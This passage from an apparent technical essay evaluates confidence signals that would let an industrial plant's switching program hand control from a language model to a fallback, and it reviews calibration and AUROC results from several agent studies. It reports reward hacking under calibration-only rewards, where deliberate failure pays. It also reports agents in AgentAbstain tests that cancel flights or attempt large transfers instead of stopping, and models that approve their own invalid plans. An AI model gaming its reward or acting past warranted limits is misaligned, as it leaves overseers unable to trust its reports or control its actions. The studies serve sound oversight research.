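The mask $m$ is 1 if the sensors can see the vehicle and 0 otherwise, $\tilde c_i$ is the newly computed agreement, and $\kappa_r$ sets the weight of the reward. Since $\gamma_t$ lies between 0.95 and 1, the worst reward moves the score only 5% of the way towards 0.5. A score of 1 becomes 0.975, and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.215, so a crash makes the system trust a doubtful answer slightly more. While a vehicle stays in view, the old score drops out of the formula, so a run of bad outcomes no longer affects the score once the five answers agree again. Cui and colleagues describe the pull towards 0.5 as protection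 against overconfidence in stale outputs, and it may well serve that purpose, but it doesn't use outcomes to estimate how often the model is right.

Cui and colleagues do not say what C-TRAIL's trust score is the probability of, so a crash at a high score is not evidence for or against the score. On the simulated highway, the score settled at 0.89 under normal conditions. There, 68.4% of the relations the language model reported were correct. After C-TRAIL filtered them by trust, 89.3% were correct, and the planned trajectories succeeded 88.3% of the time. A score of 0.89 is therefore about right on average as the probability that a filtered relation is correct or that the trajectory succeeds, but 21 points too high as the probability that a reported relation is correct.

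They also tested the score by replacing 40% of the relations with random wrong ones from the fourth step on, and it fell from 0.87 to 0.43. This shows that the score responds to random errors, which tend to disagree with one another, but not that it would respond to an error that all five answers share. The test also doesn't show whether 0.43 was the correct value. If the score is meant to be the probability that a reported relation is correct, accuracy after the replacement would be roughly 0.6 × 68.4%, or 41%. The score of 0.43 would then be about right during the fault, and the earlier 0.87 would be far too high against an accuracy of 68.4%.

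The score is still useful. Without the trust weighting, C-TRAIL's success rate on the highway fell from 88.3% to 72.4%, and a weight inside a search does not have to be a probability. But Cui and colleagues also propose using the score to decide when to hand over control. When trust falls below a threshold, the planner would continue without the language model's guidance.

Plain tree search succeeded only 22.3% of the time on a highway with unfamiliar traffic, while unfiltered guidance from the language model reached 74.8% on the ordinary highway. The two conditions differ, and the guidance may be worse than nothing at the low-trust steps, but averages over whole scenarios can't show whether it is. C-TRAIL's developers could start by choosing an event whose probability the trust score should represent, such as every relation in the current answer matching the measured positions of the vehicles.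 C-TRAIL already checks relations against those positions, so they could group the recorded steps by trust score and count how often the event occurred in each group.

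## Where a confidence signal can come from while the system runs

The argument for switching also needs evidence that arrives while the system can still act on it. In the plant, the model answers in twenty seconds and its targets then hold for five minutes, which leaves time for a few more calls. A robot that needs a command every second can only use a signal that comes almost free with the answer. The main sources differ in what they cost, what access they need and which errors they tend to miss:

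| Source | Extra model calls in the plant | What it needs | An error it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | None | Only the text of the answer | A mistake the model gives no sign of noticing |
| Token probabilities | None | Probabilities from the model's supplier | A routine answer to a misread situation |
| Agreement among five samples | Four: 20 seconds in parallel, 80 in sequence | Some randomness in the answers | A mistake that all five samples share |
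| Features of the whole run | None | Token probabilities at every step, and past runs with known outcomes | A failure that leaves the probabilities unchanged |
| Classifier on internal activations | None | The model's weights, and past runs with known outcomes | A failure unlike those in the past runs |
| Check before execution | None for a rule, one for a second model | A rule or a checker | An error that the checker shares |
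| Past outcomes in similar conditions | None | Records that include outcomes | Anything new |

Most of these sources would miss the stuck thermometer described earlier, because nothing in the model's input looks unusual. Only a check that reads a second thermometer would catch it.

### Asking the model

The prompt for the two targets can also include a request for the probability that the tank stays below 88 degrees for an hour. This adds a few tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, to the reply. But the model generates the probability as it does the rest of its text, and ordinary training does not tie that number to how often the tank actually stays below 88 degrees.

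Most studies judge confidence scores by calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, after grouping cases by stated probability. AUROC measures discrimination, as the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correct answers. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

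Models differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared several models on questions about medicine, finance and general knowledge. GPT-OSS 20B consistently stated too much confidence, while Llama 3 8B tended to state too little or varied by subject. A fixed discount on stated confidence therefore cannot correct every model.

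Long tasks do not seem to make stated confidence more useful. Lin and colleagues ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number, which in the plant would correspond to elapsed time.

### Training the model to state an honest number

Training that pays only for correct answers encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and a wrong answer costs nothing extra. The obvious remedy is to pay for accurate confidence. Let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome is good and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $p$ be the true chance of success. A common choice of reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$. Its expected value is

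$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(c-Y)^2\big]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c=p$ and negative otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being correct. That reward is then $1-p(1-p)$, which equals 1 when either success or failure is certain. A model with a 70% chance of answering correctly gets an expected reward of 0.79 if it tries, but 1 if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which trained for calibration alone, can be exploited in this way.

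Their own method, called RLCR, adds the task reward:

$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, and an honest model earns $p^2$, which rises with the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Honest model's reward, calibration only | Honest model's reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
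| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can make deliberate failure the better strategy again. A model that has an even chance of success and reports 50% confidence gets an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while a model that is sure to fail and reports zero confidence gets zero. Damani and colleagues show that the incentive to succeed survives if the penalty is bounded and suitably scaled, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

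On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% with the ordinary reward. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

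The training carried over only partly to other subjects. On six question sets outside its training, the model's calibration error averaged 0.21. That is less than half the 0.46 of the conventionally trained model, but a plant could not rely on a threshold of 0.9 when the signal is typically off by about 0.2. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a newer method that has the same form of reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

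When a model controls a process instead of answering a quiz, training with a reward that grows with $p$ pushes it towards commands that make success likely, however success is defined. If $Y$ records only whether the tank stayed below 88 degrees, the model can earn nearly the full reward by keeping the tank cold and making little product. $Y$ therefore has to include what the owner wants from the batch. Hathidara's trained agent comes closer to this, since its confidence refers to the success of whole episodes.

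### Whether agents stop by themselves

If a model could recognise the cases it should not handle, it might decline them and leave them to the fallback, and the switching program would hardly need a confidence score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models for this ability in *AgentAbstain*, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes it wrong or unsafe to proceed, such as a missing parameter, a failing tool or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask.

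An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Across the models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of those they should not have done.

The agents' average pair score was highest, at 67%, when they lacked a suitable tool and lowest, at 28%, when their evidence conflicted. The second result is worrying for the plant, where a log entry that contradicts a measurement is a typical reason to hand over. The agents also stopped no more reliably on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three attempted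 a simulated transfer of $5,000,000, which failed only because the account held too little money.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model that could do a job was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the altered version of that job. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek series were better at acting but somewhat worse at stopping. All 17 models date from May 2026 or earlier. Later models may do better, but greater general ability does not guarantee it.

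A refusal is still informative. Agents stopped correctly on 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped and wrongly on at most 19.4% of the others, so a refusal was at least three times as likely when it was warranted. A switching program could reasonably hand over control whenever the model refuses, but it should not treat the lack of a refusal as a sign that it is safe to continue.

### Token probabilities

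A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. If the supplier provides these probabilities, they are available as soon as the answer is. A program can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or compute the entropy of the whole distribution at each token. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the text was to the model. If the model always writes "80.0" on a quiet day, that token will have a high probability, and it will be just as high on a day when the model has misread a warning in the log. Token probabilities can also fall when the same command can be phrased in different ways, such as "hold at 80" and "keep at 80", because the probability is split between them.

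Reasoning before answering can also make answer probabilities less reliable. By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be, so the last tokens are probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of answer probabilities to this effect. On HotpotQA, these probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36, although their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of any signal in the comparison. On mathematics, which depends more on long reasoning, their AUROC was 0.52. Designers therefore cannot assume that a probability that discriminates well on one kind of task will do so on another.

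### Agreement among repeated samples

A program can ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, as C-TRAIL does with its five answers about each vehicle. Plain counting works for multiple-choice questions but treats two wordings of one answer as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to avoid this. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups.

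Suppose five calls return target temperatures of 79.8, 80.0, 80.1, 80.2 and 84.0 degrees. All five differ as strings, so the entropy is at its maximum, $\ln 5=1.61$. If the designers decide that targets within half a degree of 80 are equivalent for this tank, four answers fall in one group and one in another, and the entropy drops to 0.50. The designers need to know the tank to make that decision. The system's choice of answer also matters, because the 84.0 might come from the only call whose answer reflected the log.

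Five samples give only a coarse estimate of how consistent a model's answers are. A model that departs from its most common answer 45% of the time will still give that answer all five times in about 5% of cases. The samples must also include some randomness, because a model set to always choose the most probable token will return nearly the same answer on each call, whether that answer is right or wrong.

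More samples cannot reveal an error that they all share, which was also a limit of C-TRAIL's score.

Agreement can be used to choose the best of several answers to one question or to identify which questions are too hard. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on uncertainty, reports a 2025 finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that these two uses can conflict. Signals that were well calibrated across questions were often poor at separating right from wrong answers to a single question. A handover depends on the comparison across situations. Improving results by picking the best of five targets therefore doesn't show that a method can detect periods when the model's decisions are worse.

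### Features of the whole run

The average token probability of a long run can hide one badly uncertain step. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, published in January, therefore kept more of the detail. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration or HTC, computes 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a complete run. Nineteen describe how confidence changes from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how steady the probabilities are, and five describe the length of the run and its steps. A logistic regression turns the list $x$ into a probability of success:

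$$\hat c=\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from past runs with known outcomes, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. One version of HTC discards the features that contribute little.

They tested it on agents answering questions from eight benchmarks, with at most 500 tasks from each. The table below covers SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and HLE, an exam meant to be hard even for experts. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC. The rescaled row uses temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores by one fitted constant.

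| Signal | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probability in the last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced set of features | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

HTC is best in every column, but most of the drop in calibration error on HLE, from 0.656 to 0.031, may come from learning that the agent usually fails this exam. A signal that gave every HLE question the agent's average success rate would also have a calibration error near zero, with an AUROC of 0.5. HTC's AUROC of 0.644 is only slightly above that of the stated confidence. On GPQA, HTC improved discrimination as well as calibration.

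HTC transfers unevenly to new kinds of task. A version trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA its error was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an error of 0.504 on HLE, yet its AUROC was 0.645, the same as with local training, so it ranked the runs equally well but gave them the wrong probabilities. Something similar could happen at a plant that changed its product, and a program that hands over control when confidence falls below 0.9 would then do so far too seldom or far too often.

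Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, the version trained on all seven had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the version trained on GAIA alone. However, its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

Some of HTC's success depends on the kind of task. On the pooled data, the five length features alone reached an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.843 for all 48 features. Agents that struggle tend to produce runs of a different length. The benchmarks also differ in length and difficulty, so a long run may partly indicate a hard benchmark. In the plant, every batch has 96 decisions and every answer consists of two numbers, so length would carry very little information.

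Computing the features takes under 10 milliseconds for 2,000 tokens, and the regression takes under one, but HTC as tested needs the complete run. That is early enough for a question-answering agent, since nobody has used the answer yet. In the plant, the score would arrive when the batch was finished. Zhang, Xiong and Wu prove that an ideal predictor with access to more of the run never does worse than one with access to less, and they propose versions for unfinished runs. They did not test these versions, and the proof does not show how well one would perform at decision 30 of 96.

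### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model produces a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. These might contain information about the likely outcome that the output does not. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tried two ways of reading activations from agents that solve programming tasks in up to ten turns.

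Latent Trajectory Dynamics measures how far the activations move during a run. If $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$ are the activations at two successive points, such as the end of the reasoning and the end of the action, one of its measures is

$$d=1-\frac{h_t^{\top}h_{t+1}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert}$$

This is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The method summarises these movements in 28 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. The Action Representation Probe instead takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a regression to those.

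Mammen and colleagues compared the Action Representation Probe and Latent Trajectory Dynamics with HTC and with a recalibrated token probability, using three open models on shell commands, database queries and Python functions. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the Action Representation Probe had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.70 for HTC. It beat HTC in every combination except shell commands with a DeepSeek model, where the agent had succeeded in only about 45 of 200 tasks. A probe with 64 inputs is hard to fit with so few successes. Latent Trajectory Dynamics was less convincing, as its AUROC fell below HTC's in four of the nine combinations.

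The recalibrated token probability had the lowest calibration error in four combinations. On shell commands with the DeepSeek model, its calibration error was 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.482, which is about chance level, so it was useless for deciding when to switch to the fallback.

Mammen and colleagues replayed stored runs through the models to recover the activations. A live system computes these activations anyway, so reading them requires no extra model calls. The probe doesn't use the final step, in which the agent submits its work, so the score could be ready in time to stop the submission, but the agent's earlier commands would already have run. As with HTC, nobody has yet shown how early in a run the signal becomes useful.

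Other evidence that activations can signal confidence is weaker. Damani and colleagues fitted a simple linear probe to their conventionally trained model and got an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, while a second language model trained to judge the same answers reached 0.66. Mammen and colleagues also got their results from fairly small coding models with public weights. A plant that rents its model over a network has no access to the activations, so it could not use either activation-based method.

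### Checking a command before it takes effect

A rule is the check that takes the least computation. A few lines of code can reject any target above 92 degrees or any change of more than five degrees in a single step. Where the consequences of a command are harder to see, a program can simulate them or query another model.

TrustBench, which Sharma and colleagues published in March 2026, combines several checks after an agent chooses an action and before the action runs. It first calibrates each agent's stated confidence separately for each field. A judging model scores past answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency, and a fitted curve that never decreases maps each level of stated confidence to those scores. At run time, TrustBench gives the mapped confidence a weight of 0.3. The other 0.7 goes to checks that don't require a known correct answer, such as whether a cited source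 exists and whether the data are recent. The total determines whether the action proceeds, triggers a warning or is stopped.

With a mapped confidence of 0.9 and a check score of 0.4, the total is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$. This total is not defined as the probability of any event. Because the model's confidence has a weight of 0.3, it can change the total by at most 0.3.

Sharma and colleagues report 87% fewer harmful actions, with a median delay below 200 milliseconds. They count false answers to general-knowledge questions as harmful, along with unsafe doses and improper transactions. They measured the reduction on actions they had already identified as harmful, so a program that blocked everything would score 100%. They say that agents still completed most tasks and that false blocks were rare when the checks suited the field, but they give no figure for either.

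Mapped confidence alone reduced harm only marginally. Nearly all of the benefit came from the added checks, which were specific to their field. When Sharma and colleagues applied one field's checks to another, the rate of harmful actions was 25% to 35% higher.

TrustBench has a weakness common to any method that uses one model to check a similar one. Its judge was a small Llama model, and one of the agents it judged was Llama 3 8B. Models from one family have learned from much of the same text and probably share many misconceptions. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the judge marks it correct, and the error counts in the curve as evidence that the agent's confidence is reliable.

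The worst case is a model that judges its own work. When GPT-4 checked its own toy-block plans, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. It accepted 92 plans in total, of which 54 (59%) were valid. Because 55% of all the plans were valid, a plan GPT-4 accepted was only slightly more likely to be valid than one picked at random. Its rejections were far more informative, since seven of the eight rejected plans were invalid, but it rejected too few for this to help much.

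Current models would surely do better than GPT-4 on toy blocks, but more recent figures, which measure the weakness less directly, suggest that it has not gone away. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, 74% of the failures to stop on a problem that appeared during the task came after a tool's output had shown the agent the problem. If the same model is asked to check that output again, it may well miss the problem again. Judges do much better when they are given the right answer. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark their agents' answers against a key, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of cases, but no such key exists for a running plant.

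A checker from a different supplier, or one with its own measurements, should make fewer of the same errors as the controller. This independence matters more than general ability. Suppose the model's targets are bad in 10% of cases. A checker that misses a fifth of these at random lets bad targets through in 2% of cases. A more capable checker that shares the cause of most of the errors, and so misses 84% of them as GPT-4 did, lets bad targets through in 8.4% of cases.

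A model can influence any confidence signal it produces, whether the signal is a stated number, a set of samples or a pattern of activations.

### Past outcomes in similar conditions

A record of past outcomes can provide a confidence signal without relying on the model's assessment of itself. In the plant, a program could find earlier decisions with the same kind of feed, batch stage and model version, then report how often the tank stayed below 88 degrees for the next hour. The lookup takes almost no time.

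The difficulty is choosing which past decisions count as similar. If 36 of 40 comparable decisions turned out well, the estimated success rate is 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.96. That estimate is steady, but it may not fit the present decision. If the program also requires the same supplier and the same outside temperature, the cases fit better, but perhaps only three remain. Even if all three turned out well, that would still be compatible with a success rate of 37%, so three cases are too few to support an estimate.

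The record also always lags somewhat. An hourly forecast can only be checked after an hour, and a batch result has to wait for the laboratory. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the count, strictly speaking, starts again at zero.

In practice, a record of past results works best combined with a faster signal. HTC, the two activation methods and TrustBench all start with a number that is available immediately and use past results to learn how reliable it is, although in TrustBench those results are a judge's opinions. The supply of labelled cases is therefore a practical limit. HTC outperformed more complicated predictors with 100 to 400 labelled runs from SimpleQA, a small number for an agent that answers questions all day. The plant completes three batches a day and would need more than four months to collect 400. Hourly outcomes would provide as many cases in 17 days,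 but the eight hours of one batch share a feed, a crew and a history, so they contain less information than eight separate batches.

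## Testing a confidence signal before it is used

Suppose the plant's engineers want to predict whether the tank will stay below 88 degrees for the next hour, and they have a confidence signal that is ready within seconds. Before the switching program acts on the signal, they need records of the signal's values and what happened after each one. For decision $i$, let $c_i$ be the signal's value and $Y_i$ be 1 if the tank stayed below 88 degrees for the next hour and 0 otherwise.

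The third premise of the argument for switching requires the signal to be calibrated and to discriminate. A good result on one of these properties is no evidence of the other.

### Four measures

Calibration error and AUROC, described earlier in words, have exact formulas. Sort $n$ decisions into $M$ groups by signal value, and let group $m$ have $n_m$ decisions, an average value $\bar c_m$ and a share of good outcomes $\bar Y_m$. The expected calibration error is

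$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar Y_m-\bar c_m\big|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the signal and the outcome:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i)^2$$

AUROC counts a tie between a good case $i$ and a bad case $j$ as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid Y_i=1,Y_j=0)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j\mid Y_i=1,Y_j=0)$$

The risk-coverage curve most closely matches how a switching program works. For a threshold $\gamma$, the program leaves the model in control whenever $c_i\ge\gamma$. Coverage is the share of decisions left to the model, and risk is the share of those decisions that turn out badly. Varying $\gamma$ traces the curve.

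| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Do the stated probabilities match the frequencies? | Whether good and bad cases get different values |
| Brier score | How close are the values to the outcomes overall? | Whether a poor score comes from wrong values or uninformative ones |
| AUROC | Do good cases get higher values than bad ones? | Whether the values are probabilities at all |
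| Risk-coverage curve | How often does the model fail on the decisions it keeps? | How the fallback does on the rest |

Calibration error also depends on how the decisions are grouped. Suppose a perfectly calibrated signal gives values close to 0.9, and the engineers sort 100 decisions into ten groups of ten. Chance alone will produce a calibration error of about 0.07 on average. With all 100 decisions in one group, it will be about 0.02. Lin and colleagues point out that the choice of groups can even change which of two signals looks better. A calibration error therefore means little unless the number of groups and cases is reported with it.

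### Two signals with no calibration error

Signal A reads 0.90 for every decision, and 90% of the decisions turn out well. Signal B reads 0.99 for half the decisions and 0.81 for the other half, and 99% and 81% of them turn out well, respectively. Both signals have a calibration error of zero. Signal C is a badly scaled copy of B that reads 0.60 where B reads 0.99 and 0.50 where B reads 0.81.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Risk at 50% coverage |
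|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Signal B | 0 | 0.082 | 0.75 | 1% |
| Signal C | 0.35 | 0.206 | 0.75 | 1% |

Signals A and B are both calibrated, but only B can guide a handover. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 turn out badly. Five of these are among the 500 that B scores at 0.99, and 95 are among the 500 it scores at 0.81. Handing over the lower-scored half therefore takes 95 of the 100 bad decisions away from the model. Signal A gives every decision the same score, so a program using it can only hand over all decisions, none, or a random selection. Handing over a random half would remove about 50 of the bad decisions.

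The difference between A and B looks small on the Brier score because failures are rare. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating good cases from bad, plus $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall success rate. With $p=0.9$, the last term is 0.090, while the reward is 0.0081 for signal B and zero for signal A. Reporting $p(1-p)$ next to any Brier score helps because anyone who knows the success rate can achieve that score by always forecasting $p$.

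Signal C scores worst on two of the four measures, but one line of code can fix it by replacing 0.60 with 0.99 and 0.50 with 0.81. Replacing values in this way can't help signal A, so engineers should worry less about a high calibration error in a test than about an AUROC near 0.5.

Real signals show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared HTC with a rescaled token probability on GPQA. Rescaling made the calibration error much lower but did not improve AUROC. The rescaled probability had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every question.

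### Training an agent to forecast its own success

In the most detailed test of a stepwise signal so far (October 2026), Hathidara trained an agent to state the probability that its current episode would succeed. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. At each step, it picked one action from a list and then wrote the probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. It worked in ALFWorld, TextWorld's text-adventure games, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

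Hathidara used a training method called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training reinforces whatever did better than the group's average. Since GRPO produces these attempts anyway, their outcomes provide free labels for the confidence numbers. In live training, step $t$ of attempt $i$ was reinforced in proportion to

$$(Y_i-\bar Y)+(r_{i,t}-\bar r)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome of the attempt, $\bar Y$ is the group's success rate, and $\bar r$ is the group's average step reward. The step reward $r_{i,t}$ was mainly $1-(c_{i,t}-Y_i)^2$, the reward for accurate confidence described earlier. It also included a small bonus for writing the number in the right format and another that depended on the number's value. In two of the four versions that Hathidara trained, this second bonus rewarded values near 50, and in the other two it rewarded values far from the group's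 average confidence.

One set of experiments was offline, meaning that the agent learned from recordings of its untrained self and never acted on its own new outputs. Its AUROC rose from about chance to between 0.68 and 0.85:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
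| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Steps in the top tenth by confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful episode. But the regression in the last column of the table ignores the confidence number and still does better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. Failed episodes tend to run until the step limit, so a late step probably belongs to a failed episode, and identifying late steps requires only a step counter.

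Some of the improvement remains after this control. When Hathidara removed whatever step number and output length could predict, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.626 in ALFWorld, 0.677 in TextWorld and 0.811 in WebShop, while the untrained agent's values were close to 0.5. The WebShop result is the highest but also the least certain, because it depends on only 18 to 23 successes.

The untrained model's token entropy, averaged over its output, also predicted success well in ALFWorld. Its AUROC was 0.741, higher than that of the model's stated confidence after training. Training then made entropy less useful by lowering it at every step, even in episodes that failed, and in TextWorld its AUROC fell to 0.399. Anyone who trains a model to state its confidence should therefore test the other signals again afterwards.

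The exact formula for the confidence reward made little difference in WebShop. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 with overlapping intervals, while training on the task alone gave 0.56.

The study's other main result comes from live training in ALFWorld, where the agent learned from its own attempts. Four versions of the reward each cut the calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to below 0.12. As Hathidara says, much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Before training, about 20% of episodes succeeded, but these were short and contained only 5.7% of all steps. The agent's average stated confidence was 0.475 before training and between 0.08 and 0.16 afterward.

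A constant forecast of 0.057 would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best beat the constant by about a fifth and the worst matched it. Over the first three steps of each episode, where the success rate is 20%, a constant forecast of that rate would have scored 0.161. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157 on those steps, and the untrained agent scored 0.229, which is worse than the constant.

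### What the agent learned to foresee

An AUROC compares good cases with bad ones, so its meaning depends on which cases are paired. A step can deserve high confidence because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of how far the episode has progressed. Hathidara separated these three reasons by restricting the pairs. The results below are from ALFWorld and cover the first three steps, except in the last row, which covers all steps.

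| Comparison | Steps it compares | What can raise it | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful episode with any step of a failed one | Easy tasks, position in the episode, foresight about the attempt | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task | Steps of different tasks, each given its task's average confidence | Easy tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
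| Within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position, foresight about the attempt | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task | The same task at the same step number | Foresight about the attempt | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The pooled value rose in all four versions. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for writing the number in the right format gained just 0.019, so the improvement came from the confidence reward. The step number alone is no better than chance over these three steps, so it can't explain the improvement.

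The agent seems to have learned to recognise hard tasks earlier. At the first step, before it had received any feedback, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 after training. In a separate check on 64 tasks, where the untrained agent always chose its most probable output, it wrote a confidence of exactly 50 at the first step of every task.

The ALFWorld results show no sign that the agent learned to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Before the experiments, Hathidara had named the within-task comparison over the first three steps as the deciding test, and none of the four versions passed it. However, only 7 to 13 tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

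TextWorld gave a more hopeful but probably weak result. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps on tasks that both agents attempted, but the trained agent still reached only 0.506, compared with 0.517 for the format-only control. Live training in WebShop was uninformative because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes. With a 14-billion-parameter version of the model in ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC rose by 0.032, with an interval that includes zero.

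In the plant, a signal like this might show at eight in the morning that an order is difficult for the model, which helps in deciding who should start the batch. It would not necessarily show at eleven that the model has begun to mishandle an order it usually manages, and a handover in the middle of a batch depends on detecting that change.

Even for choosing tasks, the gain from training was limited. Attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of about 35% both before and after training. But the success rate among the most confident tenth of early steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

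### Errors that change sign during a run

Calibration can also change as an episode goes on. Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. At chosen checkpoints in each run, the agent states the probability that the run will succeed. Write $\hat R(h_t^{(j)})$ for its forecast at checkpoint $t$ of run $j$, and $Y^{(j)}$ for how the run ended. All the forecasts go into one pool, which is divided into groups $\mathcal I_m$ of similar forecasts:

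$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|\mathcal I_m|}{n_{\text{ck}}}\left|\frac{1}{|\mathcal I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in\mathcal I_m}\Big(Y^{(j)}-\hat R(h_t^{(j)})\Big)\right|$$

Here $n_{\text{ck}}$ is the total number of checkpoints. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the signal. If the signal determines when a run stops, it also determines which checkpoints exist, so Lin and colleagues advise switching off this stopping rule during testing or correcting for its effect. The measure doesn't require labels for individual steps, since each forecast concerns only the final outcome.

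TC-ECE pools the checkpoints, so a forecast that is too low early and too high late can still score well. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, which is the average forecast at a given step minus the success rate of the runs that reach that step. A positive gap means overconfidence at that step.

Lin and colleagues applied both measures to four models. Two answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, taking about three steps per question. The other two ran 512 and 416 episodes in ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per episode. As a baseline, they fitted a regression that predicts success from the step number alone.

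| Model and task | TC-ECE of stated confidence | Early gap | Late gap | Does stated confidence rank runs better than the step number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 | Slightly, but not reliably (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 | Yes |
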